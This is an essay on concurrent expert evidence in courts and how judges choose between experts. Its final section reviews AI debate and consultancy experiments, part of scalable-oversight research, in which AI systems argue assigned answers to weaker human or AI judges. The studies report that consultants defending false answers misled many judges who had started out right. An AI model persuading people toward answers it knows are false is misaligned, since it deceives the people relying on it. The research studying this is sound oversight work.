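The members who rated the procedure had also chosen the cases for it. They had turned down 45 others that met the basic conditions, most often because the experts had different levels of expertise, and they sometimes worried that one expert would dominate. At least 37 of the cases they chose ended without a concurrent hearing, mostly because the parties settled. A few members thought the prospect of two doctors facing each other had encouraged settlement. The 26 responses therefore come from cases in which the members already expected the method to work and the parties had not settled.

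The Administrative Appeals Tribunal (2006) reports on a study of concurrent evidence that finished in November 2005. Tribunal members considered using concurrent evidence in close to 200 cases and used it in almost 50, all but one of them about workers' compensation or veterans' entitlements. Members, lawyers and experts were generally satisfied with it. The study's main conclusion about time was that concurrent evidence did not make most hearings longer.

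Western Australia's State Administrative Tribunal went further and made the method routine. Its page on *Expert Conferrals* describes a standard procedure in which experts confer, write a joint report and testify together. LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, introduces research on the views of experts who appeared there over ten years. The research considers the usual claims that the procedure saves time and money, identifies the real issues, reminds experts that they are not advocates and improves the questioning. Experts can judge well whether they had a proper chance to explain themselves, but they are poor judges of whether the tribunal then chose the right opinion, since each presumably thought their own was right.

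The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, has kept concurrent evidence. Its January 2026 practice direction covers the objective of concurrent evidence, the cases that suit it and how to decide whether to use it (Administrative Review Tribunal, 2026).

### Manchester and Re Baby X

Rupert Jackson, an English appeal judge who reviewed the cost of civil litigation in 2009, visited Australia that year and came back wanting to try concurrent evidence. English courts had less to gain from it than Australian courts, because their judges already tended to hear opposing experts one after the other, and the experts met and wrote joint statements before trial.

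A voluntary pilot began in Manchester in June 2010. Judges could suggest the method for suitable cases, but not if a party seriously doubted an expert's credibility or independence. This exclusion made sense because a lawyer may need a long cross-examination to expose a bad expert, but it left out many of the experts who cause most concern.

Professor Hazel Genn had few cases on which to base her evaluation of the pilot. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Concurrent expert evidence hot tubbing recommended as optional procedure* (2012), the parties agreed to use the method in some 18 cases, but only three had used it at trial by the time of her interim report. The others had mostly settled. Genn sent questionnaires to the judge, lawyers and experts, and their answers were mixed but broadly positive, according to Solicitors Journal's *In the hot seat*. Genn thought the main benefits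 were efficiency and the ease of giving evidence and examining differences of view. An article in the New Law Journal described it as curious that a report based on "admittedly slim evidence" should support a change in the rules, but the rules were changed in April 2013.

David Waksman, the judge who led the pilot, was more enthusiastic. In an appendix to Jackson's lecture, he recalled valuers, accountants, engineers and handwriting experts using the method, and said that nobody rejected it merely because the subject was too technical. He found that the discussion could narrow the experts' differences, and at worst it left the judge with a clear note of what they really disagreed about. He thought the method was especially suited to cases that were only just unsuitable for a single joint expert.

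The best-known English example is *Re Baby X*, a 2011 family court dispute about the care of a disabled child. Three experts gave evidence on the main issues. Mr Justice Ryder heard them together and asked each the same questions, one topic at a time. Their evidence took four hours, when it might have taken two days, and Ryder noticed that the experts kept to the main issues instead of scoring points.

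Other judges have reported smaller savings. Mr Justice Roth heard two economists together for a day in *Streetmap v Google*, a 2016 competition case, and thought the usual method would have taken two days. In *Fluor v ZPMC*, the judge estimated three days instead of five. All these figures compare a real hearing with one that never took place. The judges had plenty of experience of ordinary hearings, so they were probably right that they saved time, but they could only guess how much.

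### What judges, lawyers and experts said in 2016

The Civil Justice Council, an official advisory body, reviewed the method three years after the rule change and reported the results in the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Concurrent Expert Evidence and 'Hot-Tubbing' in English Litigation since the 'Jackson Reforms'* (2016). The council sent a questionnaire to about 50 judges, and 14 replied. It also heard from 33 lawyers and 51 experts, but their response rate is unknown because the council invited them through blogs, articles and professional bodies.

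The table shows how many of those who answered thought that concurrent evidence did better than other methods.

| | Judges (6) | Lawyers (32) | Experts (51) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved hearing time | 100% | 56% | 73% |
| Saved the parties money | 33% | 28% | 45% |
| Improved the quality of the evidence | 83% | 84% | 59% |
| Helped the court decide disputed issues | 100% | 94% | 71% |

The high percentages in the judges' column come from only six people, so 100% means six judges and 83% means five. Only judges who had ordered the procedure answered these questions, and they may well have ordered it because they already liked the idea.

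The lawyers' answers are of little use for judging how the method works in English courts, because only four of them had seen it used in one. Twenty-one had seen it in arbitration, where the parties choose and pay a private decision-maker, and some arbitrators are specialists in the subject. One lawyer said that the arbitrator in his case was also an expert in the field and so was well placed to lead the questioning. An arbitrator with that expertise does not have the problem that Hand described.

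Fourteen of the 50 experts who answered a question about the lawyers' role said that a full cross-examination had followed the joint session. This may explain some of the disagreement about whether joint sessions saved time, because five of the lawyers who did not report a saving had also seen full cross-examinations.

The experts were the least impressed with the quality of the evidence, and they split almost evenly on whether the method made experts more neutral, with 44% saying it did and 42% saying it did not. Reducing partisanship was one of the main reasons Australia introduced concurrent evidence. A laboratory test found no sign that writing a joint report closed the gap between opposing experts, although the study had sorted its experts by their existing attitudes.

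The council found it odd that the method saved time in court but did not seem to save money. A plausible explanation is that much of the work moves to an earlier stage. Somebody has to draft the agenda, the experts have to meet and write their joint statement, and the lawyers still have to prepare questions in case they need them. To lead the hearing, the judge also has to master the technical material beforehand, at public expense. Roth thought a judge asking the questions could not take proper notes and needed a transcript, which cost £800 to £850 a day. Another judge managed with his own notes and memory.

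### Confident speakers and lost cross-examination

When experts talk to each other, the more fluent one may take over. One expert told the council that the outcome was almost a matter of who dominated. Another, who already knew the opposing expert, found himself talking more and more while the other man said less. A lawyer had watched an expert defer to a senior colleague. These are individual complaints from people who chose to reply, so they don't show how common the problem is. The members of the Australian tribunal had worried about the same thing, however.

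The seating and the order of questions can put an expert at a disadvantage. In one case, the claimant's expert sat first and always answered first. The two defence experts could comment on his answers, but he had no chance to reply until he interrupted and asked the judge's permission. Such reports were not unusual. About 61% of the experts said that the judge had not alternated the order of questions, though only 25% of the lawyers said so. For 35% of the experts, the day of the hearing was when they learned that they would be testifying together.

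In a proposed guidance note, the council said judges should consider whether they are alternating which expert goes first, putting equivalent questions to each expert and seating them as equals. This should help with the mechanical problems, but it will do little for a quiet expert with a better argument, because a judge who does not know the subject may not realise there is an argument to draw out.

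The other worry is that English judges normally allow lawyers only limited cross-examination after the joint discussion. One lawyer thought this let very poor experts "off the hook". Another thought judges found it harder to spot a well-coached expert in a discussion than under cross-examination. A third had appeared before a judge who refused to allow questions on points the experts seemed to have settled in their joint report. If both experts share a mistake, as the arson investigators did, such a refusal removes the last opportunity to find it.

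But cross-examination also has drawbacks. Several lawyers said experts answered more clearly and less guardedly when a judge asked for help than when an opponent attacked them. One expert described the joint session as tougher, because a colleague could challenge a weak answer immediately. Jim Delany, an Australian barrister who urges caution, objects that lawyers lose control of an important part of their case. He still accepts that the method "without doubt" saves hearing time and can be very effective if everybody does their job properly.

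Jackson found that most of the judges and lawyers who told him they opposed concurrent evidence had never tried it. He also reported a poll that one set of barristers' chambers had taken of its own members. Of the 15 who replied, seven were favourable, three were hostile, four took no position, and one had forgotten that the procedure existed. Jackson had brought the method to England himself, so he was unlikely to be harsh in assessing the evidence about it.

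### Why none of this measures accuracy

Shorter hearings and satisfied participants do not show that the court preferred the right expert. Suppose concurrent evidence cuts a hearing from two days to one. If the judge picks the right expert 70% of the time under either method, concurrent evidence is worth using for the saved day alone. If accuracy fell to 60% with concurrent evidence, the saved day would come with one extra wrong decision in every ten cases. The surveys could look the same whether accuracy stayed at 70%, fell to 60% or rose to 80%.

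The judges' belief that they understood the evidence better is slightly more relevant, since a judge who has misunderstood an expert is more likely to reach the wrong decision. But a clear explanation can still be false, and a judge without training in the subject may feel most confident after hearing the expert who speaks better.

The legal scholars Edmond, Ferguson and Ward have asked what published judgments can show about concurrent evidence. English judgments have called it "extremely useful" and "very successful", and the Civil Justice Council cited such remarks as one reason for its review. A judge who writes this has usually chosen or approved the procedure, and has just used it to reach a decision she believes is correct. Cases that settle after a muddled joint session produce no judgment. A judgment can record which points the experts conceded and why the judge preferred one expert,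 and a reader can check whether those reasons are consistent. But the reader would need another source to find out whether that expert was right.

Downes complained about single experts that efficient evidence and an easier task for the judge do not show that the conclusions are correct. His complaint therefore applies to the evaluations of both reforms, including the study he later released of his own tribunal, which measured efficiency, ease and satisfaction. Concurrent evidence does at least give the judge a second opinion, but nobody in Manchester or New South Wales tested whether judges make good use of it.

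During the Manchester pilot, Waksman toured three cities with a demonstration in which two forensic accountants first underwent ordinary cross-examination and then repeated the exercise concurrently. The organisers could fairly easily have used it to test which method better helps judges reach the right answer. They could have given the accountants a problem with a known answer to argue over, shown half the judges in the audience only the first version and half only the second, and counted how many in each group got it right.

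## How judges explain their choice between conflicting reports

An English or Australian judge who chooses between experts normally has to give reasons. The reasons show which parts of the experts' work she felt able to test without having their training, though they cannot prove that she chose correctly.

English judges often take their tests from *Loveday v Renton*, a 1988 case about whether the whooping cough vaccine could cause permanent brain damage in young children. Lord Justice Stuart-Smith held that an expert's belief was not enough, however eminent the expert. He looked mainly at the reasons for each opinion and how well the evidence supported them. He also considered whether the expert was consistent, careful, precise and unbiased, how she responded to informed cross-examination, whether she conceded points that were plainly right, and whether she would reconsider her opinion in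 light of later evidence. Some of these tests resemble Goldman's cues and are open to Brewer's objection, but most concern the expert's argument rather than her standing.

### What a judge can check

An expert's assumptions are the easiest thing for a judge to check. If the judge in the flood case finds that the machinery stood in water for six hours, she can reject any valuation that assumes three days, even if she knows nothing about machinery. But she has to find the facts herself. In February 2026 the barrister Gordon Exall, who writes Civil Litigation Brief, described a family case in which a court wrongly left that task to an expert.

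A judge can also compare an expert's opinion with what other people saw. In *Davie v Magistrates of Edinburgh*, a Scottish case from 1953, a property owner said blasting for a new sewer had damaged his building. The other side's explosives experts said the blasting could not have caused the damage. The owner had no explosives expert, but his witnesses, who included an architect, an engineer and a builder, said vibration had damaged his property and the ones next to it, and the court believed them. In *TUI UK Ltd v Griffiths*, Hodge (2023) cites the case as an example of judges properly preferring witnesses who lacked the expert's speciality.

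*Davie* also shows why a judge should be careful with another common test, whether the expert is speaking within her own field. That test would have favoured the explosives experts, who lost, and in *Wells*, the spermicide case, it would have favoured the epidemiologist whom Judge Shoob discounted.

A judge can reject an expert who contradicts herself, but internal consistency doesn't show that an opinion is correct. The arson investigators who relied on false signs of arson could have applied them consistently.

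A judge can notice when an expert has no answer to the other side's best point, but this is informative only if the point is fair. In a 1931 trial over a car fire, the barrister Norman Birkett began by asking an engineer, "What is the coefficient of the expansion of brass?" The engineer did not know, and he never regained his credibility. But the answer depends on the proportions of copper and zinc in the brass, which Birkett had not given. The Australian judge Steven Rares, who retells the story in *Using the 'hot tub'*, suggests that a true expert might have asked for them. Anyone in court who knew no metallurgy would have seen only that the engineer could not answer.

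Concessions are harder to interpret. Stuart-Smith counted them in an expert's favour, but Shoob trusted Paul Stolley less because Stolley sounded less certain under cross-examination. Stuart-Smith's approach seems better, since a partisan has little reason to concede a point, but a judge must still decide whether the expert conceded something important or only admitted that nothing is certain.

A change of opinion can also count for or against an expert. In one Australian case, a valuer changed his evidence, as a careful valuer should, because experts in another field had just agreed on something that affected the cost of developing the land. In a case that Exall reported in September 2025, the experts' new approach favoured the side that had instructed them, and the court had to look at it "particularly critically". A judge doesn't need technical knowledge to ask what new information prompted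 the change and whom it helped.

Looking for bias does not help much when both experts are biased. In another case from February 2026, the judge found that each side's expert had acted as a "surrogate advocate" and had to choose between them on other grounds.

### The duty to give reasons

The leading English case on explaining this choice is *Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies* (1999). The buyers of a flat in Manchester had relied on a valuer's report and sued him for negligence, and the two sides' experts flatly disagreed. According to isurv's *Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies Ltd*, the judge said only that he preferred the defendants' experts. His judgment was 29 pages long, according to 33 Bedford Row's *Court / Tribunal duty to give adequate reasons for decision (Collatory Case)*, but it did not explain that preference.

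The Court of Appeal ordered a new trial even though, as *A Duty to give Reasons?* (2000) points out, everyone accepted that the evidence could have supported the judge's conclusion. He may therefore have chosen the right expert. The appeal judges thought that the losing side was entitled to know why it had lost, and that having to give reasons makes a judge think more carefully and so makes a sound decision more likely. The claim about sounder decisions is plausible, but the court offered no evidence for it.

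In *English v Emery Reimbold* (2002), the same court said it may be enough for a judge to explain that one expert's evidence fitted the facts better, that his explanation was more credible, or that he was better qualified or more objective. She need not write as if she knew more than the experts. In the flood case, "I prefer the company's engineer" would be inadequate on its own, but the judge could add that the owner's engineer never explained why the gap lay under only one corner of the floor.

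Judges have to take particular care when somebody's professional reputation is at stake. In *Cheal v Hale Allen* (1997), reported by isurv, a trial judge preferred the other side's expert and found a structural engineer negligent. The Court of Appeal reversed the finding and required judges to give explicit reasons for rejecting expert evidence in a professional's defence.

An appeal court will seldom overturn a judge's choice of expert when the judge has given proper reasons, even if the choice was wrong. In August 2025 Exall described appeals against such choices as rare, and the one he was reporting had failed. The duty to give reasons therefore mostly exposes missing or defective reasoning.

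### Armstrong v First York: believing the claimants over the engineer

In *Armstrong v First York* (2005), a driver and his passenger said that a bus had hit their car at traffic lights in York and injured their backs. *Trial by judge, not by expert* describes a glancing blow that left a five-inch scratch. The single joint expert, a forensic engineer, thought the damage so slight that the car had probably not moved, let alone jolted hard enough to hurt anyone (Academy of Experts' *Armstrong & O'Connor v First York*). The claimants called no technical evidence against him.

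In *Armstrong v First York Ltd*, the trial judge found the claimants honest and reliable. He could not find a mistake in the engineer's evidence, but concluded that there must be one. The bus company argued on appeal that a judge who cannot identify an expert's error has to accept the expert's opinion. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that English law relies on "trial by judge, and not by expert" and that the judge could weigh all the evidence (isurv).

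The court was right to reject the company's rule, because strong evidence against a conclusion is also evidence of an error somewhere in the reasoning behind it. A navigator standing on a beach knows that her calculations are wrong if they put her ship in mid-ocean, even if she can't find the mistake.

The trial judge may not have had evidence that strong. LCCSA's *ARMSTRONG & ANOR v FIRST YORK (2005)* (2005) justifies the decision partly by the constant possibility that an expert is wrong, particularly in a developing field. But that possibility exists in every case, so it cannot justify rejecting this engineer's evidence. The decision therefore had to depend on the claimants' honesty, and so on the judge's ability to recognise it.

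How often a judge is right to believe claimants over an engineer depends heavily on how well she can recognise dishonest ones, as an example with invented numbers shows. In 100 of 200 similar claims, the collision caused an injury. The engineer reports that the car did not move in 10 of these genuine claims and in 90 of the 100 false ones. The judge thinks 90% of genuine claimants and 30% of false ones seem honest. She will then face the conflict in *Armstrong*, between the engineer's report and a claimant who seems honest, in 9 genuine claims and 27 false ones. If she believes the claimants in these cases, she will be right only a quarter of the time. If just 5% of false claimants seem honest to her, the figures are 9 and 4.5, and she will be right two-thirds of the time.

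Judges may not be as good at telling whether a witness is truthful as the second example requires. Rares cites *Fox v Percy* (2003), in which Australia's highest court noted research casting doubt on anyone's ability to tell truth from falsehood by a witness's appearance. An honest claimant can also be mistaken, for example about the cause of a real back problem. The Court of Appeal's rule is therefore sound, but its application in *Armstrong* may not have been.

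A judge has much less freedom when nothing contradicts the joint expert. In *Montoya v Hackney London Borough Council* (2004), a joint expert said that the defects in a tenant's home did not legally count as disrepair, given the home's age and type. The trial judge found for the tenant anyway, and the appeal court reversed the decision because no evidence supported it. In *Coopers Payen*, a 2003 case about a press that fell from a trailer, an eyewitness contradicted the joint expert. Lord Justice Clarke accepted that a judge could weigh their evidence, but found it hard to imagine rejecting a joint expert who was the only witness on a topic and whose facts both sides accepted.

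### Griffiths v TUI: when nobody challenges the expert

Peter Griffiths fell seriously ill on an all-inclusive holiday in Turkey in 2014 and sued the travel company, TUI. His expert, the microbiologist Hugh Pennington, concluded in a short report that contaminated food or drink at the hotel had probably caused the illness. TUI had its own microbiologist's report but chose not to use it. It sent Pennington written questions and did not ask to cross-examine him. The afternoon before the one-day trial, it served a detailed attack on his report. Pennington had not explained, for instance, why he discounted a meal at Birmingham airport and another at a restaurant in the local town.

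The trial judge dismissed the claim, agreeing that the report left too much unexplained. The High Court reversed her decision, and the Court of Appeal restored it by two votes to one. Lord Justice Bean, dissenting, called TUI's tactics "litigation by ambush". In November 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Griffiths.

Lord Hodge held that a party who wants the court to reject a witness's evidence on an important point must generally challenge it in cross-examination. The Court of Appeal had confined this rule to attacks on a witness's honesty, but Hodge applied it to criticism of an expert's reasoning too. The expert may have a good answer, and without hearing it the judge cannot evaluate the criticism properly. The test is whether the trial as a whole was fair, and Hodge gave seven examples of when the rule may not apply:

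- the disputed point is minor
- evidence about the facts is so incredible that no explanation could save it
- the expert asserts an opinion without any reasoning
- the report contains an obvious mistake, such as a contradiction
- the facts turn out to differ from those the expert assumed
- the expert has already had a fair chance to answer the criticism, for example in reply to focused written questions
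- the report breaks the court's rules on expert evidence, if the breach is serious enough.

None of these applied to Pennington. Hodge accepted that the report was terse and left many questions unanswered, but it contained reasoning. Tests had found the parasite giardia, which is common in Turkey, and the timing fitted its incubation period of one to 14 days. Pennington had also told TUI that he considered how often Griffiths had eaten at the hotel. Hodge inferred that Pennington had weighed those frequent meals against the two eaten elsewhere, and found the claim proved.

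Hodge had to supply part of that argument himself. He reasonably thought a longer report might have been disproportionate in a claim worth little more than £29,000. But the decision is mainly about fairness between the parties, and it can make a judge accept an opinion she has good reason to doubt. The decision also gives the opposing party a strong reason to raise its criticism while the expert can still reply. Hodge pointed out that this need not cost much, because focused written questions may be enough.

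Later courts have applied *Griffiths*. Exall (2024) reported an appeal that claimants won because the trial judge had overridden an unchallenged expert report. In March 2026 he described a case in which the Home Secretary had not challenged the other side's expert, and the Court of Appeal considered that any fault lay in that failure. That November he reported a housing appeal that two claimants won largely because the trial judge had taken the wrong approach to the expert evidence and should have considered *Griffiths*.

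### Strong Wise v Esso: what a joint session settled

Concurrent evidence gives each expert a chance to answer, which Pennington never had. Rares heard *Strong Wise v Esso* (2010), a case about a container ship that dragged its anchor in a gale near Melbourne and damaged a gas pipeline. Eight experts testified in five fields, including ship handling, naval architecture and metallurgy. Before they testified, Rares ordered the experts in each field to meet without lawyers and write a joint report.

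The experts' original reports had argued at length about what happened. Once they met, each usually accepted that the other's opinion would be right if the other's assumptions were correct. Rares could therefore decide what had happened from the ordinary evidence and use the opinion that fitted those facts, without choosing between the two experts.

The joint reports also identified the points on which the experts really disagreed, and the sessions dealt with these. One expert usually summarised the issues, and the other accepted the summary or added a little. Rares says the experts quickly reached their critical disagreements, but, like many of the judges in the surveys, he is assessing a procedure that he ordered and supports.

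Geoffrey Davies, a former appeal judge in Queensland, thought the method could leave a judge with two convincing but opposing opinions from equally qualified experts, neither of whom had changed their mind. Rares replies that such fears have not come true, because joint reports often produce agreement on critical issues. Such agreement does not help a judge decide the issues on which the experts still disagree.

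### Deciding without settling the science

A judge who remains undecided can decide the case on the burden of proof. In *Loveday*, after a long hearing with experts on both sides, Stuart-Smith held that the claimant had not shown on the balance of probabilities that the vaccine could cause permanent brain damage. The claim therefore failed, although he accepted that the vaccine possibly could cause such damage and that nobody could prove the contrary.

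Judges have more recently done the same on smaller questions. In a case Exall reported in September 2025, the judge had to consider whether a car accident at a lower speed would have caused less serious injuries, and found "too many imponderables" to form a view.

A claimant doesn't have to rule out every other explanation to win. In *Griffiths*, Hodge said it was enough to discount the alternatives as less likely than the hotel's food and drink. This needs care when there are several alternatives. If there is a 40% chance that hotel food caused an illness and a 20% chance for each of three other sources, hotel food is the most likely cause, but the claimant should still lose because there is a 60% chance that the illness came from something else.

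*Griffiths* also limits how far a judge can rely on the burden of proof. In the Court of Appeal, Lady Justice Asplin had reasoned that the trial judge found Pennington's report insufficient to prove the claim, not wrong. Hodge agreed with Bean that this was hair-splitting, because the trial judge had in effect rejected Pennington's conclusion that the hotel was probably responsible. A judge may remain undecided between conflicting experts, as in *Loveday*, but cannot normally use the burden of proof to disregard an expert whom the other side could have challenged and did not.

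The burden of proof is less useful when the court has to name a figure. If the flood clearly damaged the factory floor and only the repair cost is in dispute, awarding nothing would certainly be wrong. But the judge need not adopt either expert's number. In August 2026 Exall described a case in which the experts' valuations were almost $170 million apart and the judge decided that both had used the wrong approach.

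### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Written reasons may not describe what actually persuaded the judge. Rares accepts that experts, like other witnesses, leave impressions through their manner. Courts now discourage judges from relying on such impressions. Under *Fox v Percy*, they should reason as far as possible from documents, established facts and the logic of events. A judge who follows this advice may pay less attention to manner, or a confident expert may persuade her and she may then look for documents that support him.

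In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn compared judges' stated reasons with the factors that affected their decisions. They gave American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international tribunal, and varied a weak precedent and some legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect on the decisions, but the facts about the defendant changed the outcome by about 45 percentage points. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's characteristics.

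The appeal concerned a point of law and involved no conflict between experts, so the effect may differ in size when judges choose between experts. Researchers could use the same method to test those choices by keeping the reports unchanged and varying only how confidently each expert spoke.

A judge's stated reasons can be useful even if they are not what persuaded her, as long as someone else can check them. For example, if she writes that test drilling found a gap under only one corner of the floor, a reader can compare that with the drilling records. A reader has no way to check a statement that she found an engineer impressive.

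## Experiments with AI advocates and a weaker judge

A written judgment rarely shows whether the judge chose the right expert, because usually nobody knows the correct answer. AI researchers can avoid this problem by using questions with known answers. They have AI systems argue about such a question before a less capable judge, either an ordinary person or a weaker AI model, and count how often the judge is right.

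### Debate and consultancy, step by step

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018. In the usual version, researchers give the judge a question with two possible answers and assign two AI systems, often copies of the same model, one answer each to defend. Each system writes an argument, reads the other's and replies, typically for three rounds. The judge then reads the transcript and picks an answer.

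In AI consultancy, the judge hears from only one system, the consultant. The researchers assign the consultant one of the two answers, which is correct half the time, and tell it to persuade the judge to choose that answer. The judge questions the consultant for a few rounds and then decides between the two answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares this to everyday chatbot use, where a person questions one system and then must accept or reject its answer.

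Irving and his co-authors mainly wanted a way to train AI systems. If researchers reward whichever debater convinces the judge, and lies are harder to defend than to refute, training should favour honest debaters. Most of the experiments so far test only whether a debate helps the judge.

Debate usually does better than consultancy in these tests, but we can infer little from this about neutral experts. A consultant with an assigned answer is like a party expert with no opponent, and a judge who always believed the consultant would be right half the time. A neutral expert chooses her own answer and should be right far more often. Her closest equivalent is the consultant in open consultancy, where the AI system chooses which answer to defend.

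### Why debate might favour the truth

In theory, debate can reduce a long problem to a step the judge can check. Suppose an AI system gives the total of 1,000 numbers, and the judge has time to check only one addition. An opponent says the total is wrong. The first system must then give a subtotal for each half of the list, and the opponent picks the half that contains the error. They keep dividing the list, and after about ten rounds only one addition is left. If the original total was wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong at every stage, so the opponent can follow the error down to a single addition the judge can check.

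*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows that, in theory, debate can certify the answer to any problem in a class called PSPACE if the number of rounds can grow moderately with the size of the problem. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time, and many seem far too hard for the judge to check alone. But the result assumes that the debaters play perfectly and the judge gets the last step right.

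### When the AI system chooses its own answer

Early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and his colleagues had AI systems argue about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and human judges did better than AI judges. However, the debaters could quote the story, and software verified the quotations. Judges who saw only the quotations did even better than those who also saw the arguments, so the benefit may have come mostly from the quotations.

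Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested AI judges on a wider range of questions, including maths, programming and logic. Debate again beat consultancy when the consultant was assigned an answer to defend. When the debaters had an article that the judge lacked, judges did better if they could read the article themselves than with any debate about it. When the debaters and the judge had the same information, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone.

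Kenton and colleagues also compared open consultancy with open debate, in which a second system argues against the first one's choice. The first system chose correctly on 88% of the questions about hidden articles, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of those with images. In open consultancy, right and wrong choices convinced the judges about equally. In open debate, the judges rejected wrong choices much more often, but they also accepted fewer right ones.

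Whether debate improves the judge's accuracy depends on how often the first system is right. Suppose that in open consultancy the judge accepts 90% of both its right and its wrong answers, while in open debate she accepts 80% of the right answers and rejects 45% of the wrong ones. If the system is right 88% of the time, the judge's accuracy is 80% with consultancy and 76% with debate. If the system is right 71% of the time, her accuracy is 67% with consultancy and 70% with debate. Adding rival experts to a neutral one involves the same trade-off between accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

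The results fit this pattern fairly well. On the hidden articles, where the first system was right most often, judges were more accurate overall with open consultancy than with debate. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well with either method, and weaker judges did worse with debate. The closest AI equivalent of a neutral expert was therefore at least as good as rivals overall, though debate was much better at exposing its mistakes.

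An open consultant is still an imperfect stand-in for a neutral expert. Kenton and colleagues told it to persuade the judge, whereas a court-appointed expert should volunteer her doubts. They also drew the sessions for this comparison from existing ones, choosing those in which the assigned answer matched the one the model would have chosen. All the models date from 2024 or earlier and are much weaker than today's.

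*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested something similar with 192 people. After talking to a chatbot, each person answered four hard questions, three about law or medicine and one about an invented language. Participants knew the chatbot was usually but not always right. Its initial answer was correct on three of the four questions. Half of the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers.

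Participants averaged 71%, less than the 75% they could have scored by always accepting the chatbot's initial answer. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. The two-sided arguments seemed to help when the chatbot was wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. Participants got the right answer in 72 conversations where the chatbot's initial answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they had drawn out a contradiction, worked out the answer by questioning the chatbot in several ways, or both. They were using one of Goldman's cues, but it would fail against an adviser whose wrong answers were consistent with each other.

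### Human judges who start with the wrong belief

Judges may also come to a debate with their own beliefs. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied this with 507 people recruited online. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments, such as quantum computers, images of black holes and supersonic aircraft.

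Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or have not built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. The researchers used the answers to form two roughly equal groups, one whose general belief was right and one whose belief was wrong. Participants then chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In the aircraft example, the choices were that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it had funded research but decided such flights were not viable.

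Next, the participants either read a debate between two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single consultant using the same model. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. A debater defending the false statement had to stay consistent with the false general belief, which meant denying that reliable supersonic aircraft existed. Afterwards, most participants answered the specific question again, while one group answered a different question on the same topic. Others discussed the debate before giving a final answer.

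| Procedure | Participants | Right before | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.25% | 48.75% |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 127 people | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 105 people | 50.5% | 57.1% |
| Debate, then majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
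| Debate, then vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate corrected many more people than it misled. Of the 54 people who were wrong beforehand, 19 switched to the right answer, while only four of the 38 who were right switched to the wrong one. The consultant corrected 16 of the 39 people who were wrong beforehand and misled 18 of the 41 who were right, so it was about as persuasive when wrong as when right. It also raised people's average confidence rating more, from 57 to 73, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 after debate.

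Participants with the wrong general belief gained most from debate. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, though they were still wrong more often than not. Those with the right general belief improved from 62% to 70%.

Carro and colleagues found that the 16-point improvement after debate was statistically significant. But the groups were so small that the nine-point difference between their final scores, 57.6% after debate and 48.75% after consultancy, could easily be due to chance. The debate group also started below the 50% expected from guessing, so more than half of its gain only brought it up to that level. The difference between how much the two groups improved is harder to explain by chance. Another weakness is that the researchers wrote the true and false statements themselves and had no specialists check them.

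The researchers formed the voting groups after the experiment from people who had read the same debate, then calculated how each group would have voted. If three people each have a 57.6% chance of being right and judge independently, their majority will be right about 61% of the time, so much of the gain from voting would be expected from arithmetic alone. Giving more weight to confident people's votes led two more groups to the right answer. More confident people were generally more likely to be right. Among people who had read a debate on the question they were asked, those at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, but they were only about a quarter of the total.

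Discussion after the debate did little to improve accuracy. People who talked to each other for up to ten minutes were right 63.0% of the time before the conversation and 62.2% afterwards. Among those who talked to two AI models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

### How good a single adviser would have to be

An earlier experiment can be used to estimate how accurate a single adviser must be to match a debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. These participants judged whether claims about the disease were true in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. GPT-4o served as both the debaters and the consultant. It could cite published sources, and the judges could question it.

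Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. After debate, people with mainstream beliefs were right 71.1% of the time, compared with about 56% after consultancy. Sceptics were right 69.0% of the time after debate and 64.3% after consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance. Each person judged several claims, so the 448 sessions provide less independent evidence than 448 sessions with different people would.

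When the consultant argued for the truth, it persuaded about 75% of the people who had started out with the wrong answer. It also persuaded about half of the people who had started out with the right answer to give it up when it argued for a falsehood.

Combining all the sessions, people were right about 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong. If they had responded in the same way to a consultant that was right in a proportion *p* of cases, their accuracy would have been

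0.84*p* + 0.37(1 − *p*).

This reaches debate's 70.1% when *p* is about 0.70, so a single adviser who was right more than 70% of the time would have done better than the debate. The estimate is rough, because people might trust a more reliable adviser more, and questions that an adviser gets wrong may be harder than average. But it shows how much debate's advantage over consultancy depends on the adviser being wrong half the time, as in the experiment.

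### AI judges and a critic who may agree

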